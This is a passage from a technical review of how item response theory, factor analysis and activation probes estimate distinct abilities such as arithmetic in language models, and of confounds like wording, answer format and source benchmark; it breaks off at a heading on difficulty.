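Other researchers name the abilities in advance and record which questions require them, so they don't need to find a direction. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) defined 35 mathematical abilities and estimated them for 41 models, separately on three mathematics benchmarks. For the 19 abilities with enough questions on all three, the median correlation between estimates of the same ability on two benchmarks was 0.66. Fourteen of the 19 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks.

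This is the right kind of comparison, because it tests whether the same models do better on new questions. But a model that is better at everything would have high estimates for every ability on every benchmark, so one would also need the correlation between different abilities on different benchmarks. If algebra estimates from one benchmark predict geometry estimates from another almost as well as they predict algebra estimates, they mostly reflect overall strength. All three benchmarks are mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the direction transfers to other subjects.

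Zhang and colleagues also used the estimates from one benchmark to predict answers on another, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86. They calculated the AUC separately for each model, so it measures how well the estimates predict which questions a given model gets right. A model's overall accuracy gives the same prediction for every question, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. A higher AUC therefore doesn't show that the estimated abilities predict differences between models better than overall accuracy does.

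Arda and colleagues do compare models. They used 100 skills, which a language model had identified from the questions, to predict each model's accuracy on held-out questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across the 3,811 models was 0.977, compared with 0.852 for IrtNet's predictions. The training data included other MATH questions, though, so this result shows transfer to new questions within a benchmark.

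When Arda and colleagues left IFEval, a test of following instructions, out of training, their method became worse at choosing suitable models for its questions. Thirteen of the 100 skills occur only in IFEval. An arithmetic test is less exposed to this problem, since mathematics questions remain in the training data after the virology and chemistry calculations are removed.

### Correctness directions in hidden activations

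Research on hidden activations has tested transfer between subjects more directly, although for a different kind of direction. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to answer correctly. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. To get the direction, they subtracted the mean activation for questions the model got wrong from the mean for those it got right.

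They fitted the direction to questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia, and tested it on five other datasets. These covered the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K word problems. The table shows how well the direction separated right from wrong answers for each model, measured by AUC.

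| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Plain calculations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
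| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction generalizes across factual subjects but not to mathematical reasoning, and suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. But the direction fails on word problems rather than on arithmetic in general. Its scores for plain calculations are as high as those for most factual datasets.

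One possible reason is that the difficulty of a plain calculation is easy to see from the question. Multiplying 531 by 955 is harder than adding 5 and 2, and a direction that tracks confidence could pick this up. The questions to which some models replied "I don't know" had especially low scores, which is consistent with this explanation. The difficulty of a word problem depends more on the steps needed to solve it. The example answers in the GSM8K prompt also contained only a final number, and the models got just 11–44% of the problems right.

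The activations contain some information about success on GSM8K. A direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to GSM8K itself classified 65–67% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports test scores of 0.77 and 0.64 for probes trained on GSM8K in two other models. So the poor transfer from trivia seems to come from the direction rather than from a complete absence of information.

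Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict each model's success from a text embedding of the question. On TriviaQA, the classifier beat the activation direction for five of the six models, but on plain calculations its AUC was only 0.34 to 0.53. JE-IRT also computes question embeddings from text, so its directions may not carry over to new kinds of question even if it predicts well on familiar benchmarks.

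Transfer depends on the model as well as the subject. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted correctness probes to one dataset and tested them on two others. For a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always predicting the more common outcome. For Gemma, the advantage was largest on the original dataset, but after transfer the probes did worse on average than always predicting the more common outcome.

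All these probes rank questions for one model at a time, so they can't show whether an arithmetic skill puts the same models ahead in different subjects. But their results suggest that the axis may work better if fitted to several datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted to TruthfulQA alone had an AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Joint training on three datasets improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 42 and 33 percentage points on two datasets. Fitting the arithmetic axis to GSM8K and MathQA as well as MMLU mathematics could similarly make it depend less on one benchmark's format, and the calculations in other subjects would still be held out for the test.

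## How many separate abilities the answers can support

The transfer test requires models that are better or worse at arithmetic than expected from their overall strength. If a single general factor explained all the differences between models, no such models would exist, and the models would rank in the same order along every ability direction.

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in human test scores for over a century. Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence in 1904, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 1938 Louis Thurstone described several primary abilities instead, and in 1993 John Carroll combined the two views by placing narrower abilities below a general one. A strong general factor among language models would therefore not rule out a separate arithmetic ability. The evidence for one depends on how much the models still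 differ in arithmetic after accounting for general strength.

### Signs of many abilities in JE-IRT

Yao and colleagues argue that one ability per model can't explain their data. They fitted the two-parameter formula to 3,000 test questions and let the discrimination a take negative values. For many questions a was near or below zero, so models with higher overall ability did no better on them, or did worse. For 42.5% of the questions, the fitted formula made almost the same prediction for every model, although the models all got the same result on only 2.7%.

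These results don't require a second ability. A wrong answer key can make a question's *a* negative, and guessing can bring it close to zero. The uniform predictions may reflect difficulty. If 10% of models answer a question correctly and *a* is near zero, "wrong" is the best prediction for every model.

For each pair of models, Yao and colleagues also calculated what share of the questions the weaker model answered correctly the stronger model got wrong. This share would be zero under a strict ranking, but it was well above zero for many pairs on MathQA and GSM8K.

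However, item response theory predicts such cases even with a single ability, because it gives each model a probability of answering a question correctly. If one model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 50% chance, the stronger model will miss about 30% of the questions that the weaker one gets right. The observed share is evidence of a second ability only if it exceeds what a one-ability formula predicts, but Yao and colleagues compare it with zero.

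A similar result from SkillEval has the same weakness. Arda and colleagues found that on 38% of 1,905 held-out questions, the strongest model failed but at least one model with at most 13 billion parameters answered correctly. They searched thousands of models, so some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. If 500 small models each have an independent 1% chance of guessing the answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%.

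Yao and colleagues' other argument concerns the spread of the model embeddings. They measure it by the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component. Variance spread equally over ten directions gives an effective rank of 10, while a split of 90% and 10% between two directions gives 1.4. The effective rank of the JE-IRT model embeddings was always far above one. It grew with the number of dimensions and was almost identical for the two text encoders.

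This growth is a reason for doubt, because with any encoder, random vectors also spread over more directions when more are available. The effective rank also doesn't account for the questions. With ModernBERT, the average cosine of 0.86 between a question and the mean of all questions implies an average cosine of about 0.86² = 0.74 between two random questions. If the model embeddings were spread equally in all directions, the correlation between models' abilities on two questions would equal the cosine between those questions, so it would average 0.74, or 0.60 with all-mpnet-base-v2. JE-IRT can therefore have a strong general factor even when no single direction dominates its model embeddings.

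The routing experiment remains better evidence for more than one ability, since a single ability would favour the same model on every question.

### STEM and non-STEM ability

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested for a second ability more directly. They used the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions to estimate two abilities for each model, one for the 19 science and mathematics (STEM) subjects and one for the other 38. Each question depended on only one of the two, following the MMLU designers' classification.

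The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so each accounts for 93% of the variance in the other. As a check, Paquin and Jain compared accuracy on equal-sized sets of STEM and non-STEM questions. The correlation was 0.977 after they corrected for measurement error.

They still conclude that the two abilities are separate. They estimated zero probability that the correlation exceeds 0.99, and using two abilities predicted held-out answers better than using one. The improvement was far larger than chance would explain (z = 8.2) but tiny in practice. It totaled 243.6 units of log-probability over 703,696 answers, which for each answer is like raising a predicted chance of 70% to 70.02%.

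A small average difference can hide large differences in a few models. For 83.5% of models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Qwen2-72B, however, was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM, and Paquin and Jain report that other models tuned for reasoning also tend to be stronger in STEM. Likewise, an arithmetic direction might mainly help describe the ten or so mathematics models in the EmbedLLM data.

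The classification also mixes recall and reasoning within each category. Paquin and Jain note that college biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM but requires chains of inference. This probably raises the correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability, so calculation and recall could be less closely related than those two.

Another of their tests shows that a single ability misses many differences between models on individual questions. They grouped models by overall ability and compared Llama models with another family in the same group. On 30% to 45% of the questions, one family did better by a moderate or large margin, depending on whether Llama was compared with Yi, Mixtral or Solar. The share was about seven percentage points higher for STEM questions. Different skills could cause this, but so could different training data, especially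 if some families had seen particular questions.

### Two dimensions in BenchMIRT

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies multidimensional IRT to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety, but the method does not use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time the researchers repeated the analysis from scratch. The table gives the correlation between each dimension and the models' scores on some of the benchmarks.

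| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.40 | −0.32 |

The negative values for safety benchmarks probably come from an arbitrary choice of sign, because flipping the signs of both a dimension and its weights leaves every prediction unchanged.

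No mathematics dimension appeared. General reasoning accounts for only about half of the variance in MATH scores (0.70² = 0.49), compared with 94% for MMLU-Pro. The rest of the variance in MATH scores could come from a narrower mathematical ability, measurement error or the required answer format.

Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Ten of the 16 benchmarks test safety, so a safety dimension was almost certain to appear, while the single mathematics benchmark could hardly have produced its own. Two dimensions may also be too few for the safety questions alone. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined only HarmBench and found that one dimension did not adequately explain the answers, but could not identify which abilities the additional dimensions represent.

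### Why the count depends on the models and questions

A wide range of models strengthens the general factor. Suppose a model's STEM ability is g + s₁ and its non-STEM ability is g + s₂, where g is general strength and s₁ and s₂ are independent of it and of each other. If g has variance V_g and each specific part has variance V_s, the correlation between the two abilities is

ρ = V_g/(V_g + V_s)

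A correlation of 0.965 means that the specific parts account for 3.5% of the variance. Paquin and Jain's models range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, so they differ widely in general strength, g. If we kept only models similar enough to reduce the standard deviation of g to a fifth of its current value, the correlation would fall to 0.52, even though each remaining model's specific strengths would be unchanged.

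The number of abilities found depends just as much on the choice of questions. For example, the scores on 40 benchmarks might all have correlations of 0.8 with one another, except that four arithmetic benchmarks have correlations of 0.95 among themselves. In factor analysis, a factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it explains when each benchmark contributes one unit. Here the general factor has an eigenvalue of 32.2, or 81% of the total, and the arithmetic factor has an eigenvalue of only 0.6. A common rule, due to Henry Kaiser, keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, so it would miss the arithmetic factor. If ten of the 40 benchmarks tested arithmetic, the second eigenvalue would be 1.2 and the rule would keep that factor.

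Real data can look much like this example. Arda and colleagues cite metabench, a study of about 5,000 models on six benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 79% of the variance. This result is compatible with a distinct arithmetic ability that few of the questions test.

Researchers can also describe the same data with different sets of factors. Suppose two tests have weights of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.3) on two uncorrelated factors. These weights suggest a strong general factor and a small contrast between the tests. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the weights to about (0.85, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.85), which suggest two skills, each mainly tied to one test. Both versions give a correlation of 0.72 between the tests, so researchers can't tell from the scores which is right.

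### Studies that find four or eight skills

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They kept eight factors, based on Kaiser's rule and a requirement to explain 85% of the variance. Two language models helped name each factor from the tasks with the largest weights. The names include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, and graduate-level reasoning.

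None of the eight factors is arithmetic. The MATH benchmark belongs mainly to a factor called "precision and fidelity", together with SQuALITY, a task about faithful summaries. Maimon and colleagues suggest that both require exact output. This may be true, but few people would have predicted it, and another explanation could have led to a different name. They also suggest that two tasks on the general language factor, one about news and the other about legal contracts, have in common their relative simplicity and high scores, so that factor may partly reflect how easy the tasks are rather than a skill.

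Their method also assumes that the skills are uncorrelated, so general strength can't appear as a correlation between them. It has to form its own factor or be part of several. Finding eight skills is therefore compatible with finding one dominant factor in the same scores.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied 285 language models on 12 benchmarks. They compared statistical models with one to 12 skills using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs goodness of fit against the number of parameters. The criterion improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four, so they used four.

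To give each skill a meaning, they tied it to one "anchor" benchmark that depends on that skill alone. The anchors were MATH, IFEval (following instructions), HellaSwag (common sense) and BBH (logical and linguistic reasoning). The MATH skill also had large weights for GSM8K and MMLU, but smaller ones for ARC, TruthfulQA and Winogrande, which mostly involve science, truthfulness and everyday language, respectively. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a mathematical ability that extends across benchmarks, although the anchor guarantees that one of the skills will be whatever MATH measures.

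The correlations between the four skills are lower than the correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability. For example, the correlation between BBH and MATH is somewhat more than 0.5. But Cai and colleagues calculate these correlations for differences between model families after accounting for model size and the amount of training data. Larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, so this adjustment removes part of the general factor. The two results therefore measure different things and can both be correct.

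### Naming the skills first

Researchers who use cognitive diagnosis models name the skills in advance and record them in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the question requires the skill. They then use the response matrix to estimate how well each language model has mastered each skill.

Arda and colleagues built SkillEval's Q-matrix for 9,523 questions in three steps:

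1. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed for each question, which produced 13,276 different descriptions.
2. A text encoder turned the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm grouped them into 100 skills.
3. Each question received a 1 for every skill that contained at least one of its descriptions, or about 1.5 skills on average.

Three annotators checked 780 pairs of skills and questions, and a majority agreed for 83.6% of them that the question required the skill. A neural network then estimated how well each of the 3,811 models had mastered each skill. Its weights can't be negative, so higher mastery of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of success.

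Arda and colleagues illustrate the result with one question from BBH and one from IFEval. The BBH question, about people trading books, requires tracking both a sequence of events and who holds which object. The IFEval question involves a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu.

| Skills mastered | BBH question | IFEval question |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| Only event tracking / only word limits | 33% | 97% |
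| Only object tracking / only Urdu dialogue | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

The paper describes the BBH question as conjunctive, meaning that it requires both skills, and the IFEval question as compensatory, meaning that either skill is enough. The BBH numbers only partly support the first description. In a compensatory formula, each skill adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)). On the BBH question, one skill alone raises the chance of success from 10% to 33%, which adds 1.49, and the other alone raises it from 10% to 22%, which adds 0.93. Adding both to the starting value of −2.20 gives 0.22, or a 56% chance. The observed chance with both skills is 74%, so the compensatory formula accounts for most of the advantage of having both, but not all of it.

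Models that master both skills are also likely to be stronger in general. The figures come from just two questions, so they illustrate what a diagnosis model can describe but don't show how often models need a particular combination of skills.

In a more informative check covering 41 skills, Arda and colleagues tested whether a model's estimated mastery of a skill predicts its accuracy on held-out questions that require the skill, after controlling for its accuracy on the training questions. For comparison, they shuffled the links between held-out questions and skills within each benchmark.

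| Controlling for | Real skill labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

Shuffled labels do more than half as well as the real ones, so most of the first correlation reflects which benchmark a question comes from. The real labels add something to the benchmark scores but hardly anything to the subtask scores. The skills may still be real, since subtask scores depend on them too, but the result gives little reason to prefer the 100 named skills to 38 ordinary scores for predicting which models will succeed.

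SkillEval estimates that 167 models master divisibility rules for factorials and 55 master the combinatorics of dice rolls. Of those 55, 52 also master the divisibility rules. The same pattern would appear if both skills depended on one general ability and dice rolls were simply harder, so a single scale can look like a set of skills.

A comparison of 81 base models with versions trained to follow instructions provides better evidence of separation. Eleven skills, most of them related to following instructions, were significantly higher in the trained versions, while three were lower. The average difference for MATH skills was near zero or slightly negative in most model families. Mathematics and instruction following can therefore change separately, but the comparison does not show whether arithmetic is separate from other reasoning.

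### Letting the answers correct the labels

In SkillEval, the Q-matrix stays fixed even if some of its labels are wrong. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) uses the text to make a first guess at the labels, then revises it using the models' answers. The paper applies this method to 2,765 models and 903 of the hardest MATH questions.

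The initial labels came from clustering the questions and their solutions by text embedding, which produced 28 skills and assigned one to each question. The formula treats a model as either having or lacking each skill. If a model has every skill a question requires, it answers correctly with probability c. Otherwise, it answers correctly with probability g. Both probabilities depend on the question. The method then searches for the labels, skills and probabilities that best fit the answers, with a penalty for departing from the initial labels. On average, c was 0.53 and g was 0.15.

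One question whose labels were revised asks for the possible values of a + b when two quadratic equations share a root. Its text-based label was complex numbers, probably because the solution contains r³ = 1. The revised labels were solving equations and the range of functions. Liu and colleagues point out that the solution needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers, so in this case using the answers seems to have corrected a label based on appearance.

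This is a useful example to follow for the arithmetic problem, where wording may be equally misleading. Still, a revision based on answers can reflect anything the questions share, including difficulty, and Liu and colleagues selected the examples they discuss at length. The correlation of 0.96 between a model's average mastery and its accuracy gives little information about individual skills, because an average over 28 mathematical skills should track overall mathematical performance whether or not the skills are distinct.

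The main advantage of naming skills first is that each label can be tested. If knowing which questions require a skill doesn't improve predictions, the label is not useful. The disadvantage is that a diagnosis model can't detect an ability that nobody listed.

The arithmetic axis lies between these approaches, because Yao and colleagues chose the mathematics questions in advance but interpreted the rest of the ranking afterwards. A stricter test would start with a Q-matrix with one column per subject, add a column for questions that require calculation, and check whether this column improves predictions of held-out answers more than a shuffled version of it does.

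### A shared factor without a single cause

Even a factor that predicts well may not correspond to one thing inside the models. Two theories from research on human intelligence explain how a general factor can arise without a general ability.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small, independent elements of the mind, and that scores are correlated because different tests use some of the same elements. Suppose there are N elements of equal importance and two tests use random shares p₁ and p₂ of them. On average they have Np₁p₂ elements in common, and the variances of the scores are proportional to Np₁ and Np₂. The correlation is therefore

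Np₁p₂/√(Np₁ × Np₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

If one test uses 64% of the elements and the other uses 81%, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A single general factor with weights of 0.8 and 0.9 would give the same correlation. For a language model, the elements might be pieces of knowledge or small circuits for reading a question, keeping track of quantities and choosing an option.

The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, instead explains the correlations by development. Abilities start out independent, but growth in one helps the others grow. In a simple version with two abilities, x₁ and x₂ settle at

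x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂

x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels that each ability would reach alone and M is the strength of the help. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and equally variable and M = 0.5, the correlation between the final abilities is 0.8. Something similar could happen in training if better reading helps a model learn from worked calculations, and practice with calculations helps it follow technical texts.

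The amount of computation and data used to train a language model also affects many of its abilities, so they can rise together even if no single mechanism produces the answers.

The same reasoning applies to narrower factors. If the same models did well on school arithmetic and on prevalence calculations, the two tasks might depend on a single ability or share many small elements, or the models might have been trained on similar material. The arithmetic axis would be useful for prediction in all three cases, but the effect of training a model on arithmetic alone would differ.

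### Too few models and too many relatives

A correlation of 0.965 leaves about 7% of the variance in one ability unexplained by the other, so the unexplained part has a standard deviation 0.26 times that of the ability itself. If models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the remaining differences are typically about four points. A score from 100 questions can easily be wrong by five points, so measuring such differences requires several hundred questions or a large group of models.

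Jiang and colleagues tested the reliability of IRT estimates for AI benchmarks by simulating response matrices under 18,000 conditions, with realistic question properties and ability distributions taken from six benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and methods that can handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question properties when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. Unlike these methods, JE-IRT shares information between questions through their text, but its 112 models are a small set by the standards of human testing.

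Models derived from the same base model reduce the effective number of models further. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size. If 20 models derive from one base model that chooses the first option when its confidence is low, their shared tendency will look like an ability that those 20 models have and the rest lack. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reduces this problem by selecting 114 models whose answer patterns all have pairwise correlations below 0.8.

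More models don't make up for a lack of questions. In one set of simulations with 30 skills, Liu and colleagues' method recovered the complete skill profile of 51% of the models when given 500 models and 1,000 questions. Using 3,000 models raised this to 61%, whereas using 2,000 questions with the original 500 models raised it to 92%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that weak results for individual mathematical abilities consistently came from benchmarks with fewer than ten questions on the ability. Subjects such as virology also have fewer than ten calculation questions.

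### When every model succeeds

A question that all models answer correctly provides no information about how they differ, because its column in the response matrix is all ones. A question that models almost always answer correctly provides little. Under the one-parameter formula, the information that an answer gives about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.01 when P is 99%, so it takes about 25 answers to the easier question to learn as much as from one answer to the harder one.

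In JE-IRT, training on a saturated question shortens its embedding and turns it towards the models as a group, whatever skill the question requires. Any remaining similarity to other arithmetic questions would come mainly from the text encoder. ASDiv has the opposite problem, because nearly every answer counts as wrong.

Saturation affects real benchmarks such as ToxiGen, on which models average 92% and which correlates only weakly with both BenchMIRT dimensions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues note in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that benchmarks often separate the top models poorly. Cai and colleagues describe how models became too good for the original benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard moved from these benchmarks, which included GSM8K, to harder tests such as the most difficult MATH questions.

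When every model has an ability, the answers can no longer show its direction. Refitting the arithmetic axis to current models would therefore require harder questions than those in elementary mathematics. Models would differ on competition problems, but these depend on algebra, geometry and planning as well as calculation, so the new axis could represent a different ability under the same name.

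## Ruling out wording, format and difficulty

Besides requiring calculation, mathematics questions contain more numbers than other questions, share a vocabulary, come from particular benchmarks and may be unusually hard. The arithmetic axis may reflect any of these other features. To rule one out, a researcher needs questions that have the feature but don't require calculation, or questions that require calculation but lack the feature.

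*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data. As baselines, it requires a probe fitted to random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. The surface classifier matters more here, because the random-label baseline can't show whether a probe relies on a correlate of ability, such as wording or format.

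### Numbers, vocabulary and length

Text encoders represent numerals whether or not the question requires doing anything with them. If the axis responds to numerals, questions with dates, doses or numerical options will score highly even if they require no calculation, as the top-ranked virology question does.

One test is to add an irrelevant date to a history question, or to spell out "131 Hz" in words, and see whether the alignment score changes. No language model has to answer the new versions, because the adapter computes embeddings from text alone. But a small change after spelling out the numbers would be hard to interpret. De Varda and colleagues found that models are much worse at arithmetic in words, so the two versions may require somewhat different abilities.

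Words such as "ratio" and "rate" appear in definitions as well as calculations, so an axis that follows vocabulary would score "What does prevalence mean?" about the same as a question that asks for a prevalence. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) re-examines probes for whether a model senses that it is being tested. Researchers had scored these probes on 400 prompts in two classes. A classifier that only counted words separated the classes with an AUC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other. For the arithmetic axis, one could predict each question's alignment score from its word counts and check whether calculation questions score higher than predicted.

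Many word problems describe a situation before asking anything, so the probe's scores could depend on length. If so, scores will rise or fall with word count even among questions that need no calculation. Using a reference group with the same spread of lengths as the mathematics group corrects for this. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) compared benchmark questions and chat prompts, whose median lengths were 248 and 113 characters, and matched them by drawing equal numbers of each from 30 length ranges.

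Counting reasoning steps instead of words doesn't avoid the confound with length if the count comes from the question's text. Paquin and Jain counted the words and symbols that signal a reasoning operation in each MMLU question, and the count had a correlation of 0.985 with the question's length.

### Answer format

The three mathematics subjects used to define the axis are all multiple-choice. If the reference group includes benchmarks with written answers, the axis will partly reflect the multiple-choice format. Multiple-choice questions from any subject will then score too high, and GSM8K, which has written answers, will score too low.

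Devbunova's experiment shows that a probe can detect format instead of the property it was trained to detect. It tested whether a probe for "this is an evaluation", applied to hidden activations from Llama 3.1 8B, detects a prompt's purpose or its layout. The usual training data confound the two, because evaluation prompts look like benchmark questions and other prompts look like chat. Devbunova therefore varied purpose and layout separately. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

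| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Messages from chatbot users | ordinary use | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

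The usual probe's output tracked the benchmark layout almost perfectly. Rewriting users' messages in a formal tone, without that layout, barely changed the output, so the probe was not responding to style in general.

The success of the probe trained on all four groups is less convincing because its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. It may have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and the style of DeepSeek-V3, the model that rewrote the users' messages.

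The equivalent design for the arithmetic axis has calculation and non-calculation questions, half of each with answer options and half without. Format then contributes equally to both means, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

Another check uses the response matrix. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) adapts the multitrait-multimethod design from psychology, which measures several traits by several methods to separate the effects of trait and method. Here the traits could be arithmetic and factual recall, and the methods multiple choice and written answers. If arithmetic skill affects scores more than format does, models' scores on written arithmetic should correlate more strongly with their scores on multiple-choice arithmetic than with their scores on written recall.

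### Source benchmark

Each benchmark has its own wording, format, difficulty and marking rules, so knowing which benchmark a question comes from helps a lot in predicting which models will answer it correctly. Training therefore pushes the adapter to group questions by benchmark.

The trained embeddings are tightly grouped by benchmark. Yao and colleagues report the average cosine between a question and the mean direction of its own benchmark. With all-mpnet-base-v2 it ranges from 0.87 for MMLU to 0.998 for TruthfulQA, and with ModernBERT from 0.94 to 0.996 for the same two benchmarks. TruthfulQA includes questions about health, law and finance, yet nearly all of their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

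This grouping limits what an alignment score can reveal about a single question. If u is the benchmark's mean direction, scaled to length one, and c is the question's cosine with it, then

score = c(u · v) + √(1 − c²)(r · v)

where v is the arithmetic axis and r is a vector of length one, at right angles to u, that represents how the question differs from its benchmark's average. MedMCQA has an average c of 0.978 with ModernBERT, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.21. The benchmark's direction counts almost five times as much as anything specific to the question. Two medical questions will usually get similar scores even if only one of them requires a dose calculation.

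If the benchmark a question comes from explains the axis, scores will differ between benchmarks but hardly at all between calculation and recall questions within the same benchmark. Subtracting each benchmark's mean direction before scoring removes this effect. MMLU's subjects may also form clusters, so the same correction should be made for each subject.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which each label had its own single source. They ran Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations, for abduction. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

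A probe for the source benchmark was also 100% accurate, because the two sets of labels were the same. Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove everything in the activations that source, number of options and response length could predict linearly. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, and guessing would give 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Removing the source subtracts each benchmark's average, and since each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, this also removes any average difference between types of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented them separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may remove genuine signal, and leave a milder correction that doesn't remove the source to future work.

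Their other format checks don't settle whether the probe relies on format. The probe stayed nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, which both have four options, so it was using more than the number of options. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time. This looks like a mistake, because only αNLI has two options, so a classifier that recognised αNLI and guessed between the other two datasets would be right about 67% of the time.

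Two further experiments looked for different types of reasoning in what the model did:

- Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They call this only slightly above chance, but with several hundred answers it is far more than luck would produce. Some of the agreement may come from vocabulary that the answers share with the questions.
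- They added the difference between two types' mean activations while the model reattempted questions it had got wrong. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The study tested one model with its extended reasoning switched off. It shows that a perfect probe score is worthless as evidence when the examples for each label come from a different source, but it doesn't show that the model reasons the same way on all three benchmarks.

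For the arithmetic axis, removing subject differences from the embeddings would remove the difference between the two groups, so this correction also requires labeling each question by whether it involves calculation.

### Why the raw text encoder is not a sufficient control

Yao and colleagues compared the axis with one fitted to the raw text encoder's vectors and attributed the change in ranking to ability. But the adapter can also change the ranking by reweighting features of the text, without learning anything about ability.

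Suppose a text encoder produces two numbers, one for topic and one for the presence of digits. Mathematics questions are at (1, 0.2) and reference questions at (−1, −0.2), so the difference of means lies almost entirely along topic. A virology question with digits is at (−1, 0.2) and has an alignment score of −0.92. Now suppose questions with digits are harder, and training multiplies the second number by ten because this improves the predictions. The mathematics and reference questions move to (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the virology question moves to (−1, 2), and its score rises to 0.60.

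The ranking has changed greatly and the virology question now looks like a mathematics question, but the axis still measures only topic and digits. A raw encoder can show only how the wording was embedded before training, so finding out which information in the answers changed the ranking requires a comparison with another trained adapter.

### Difficulty

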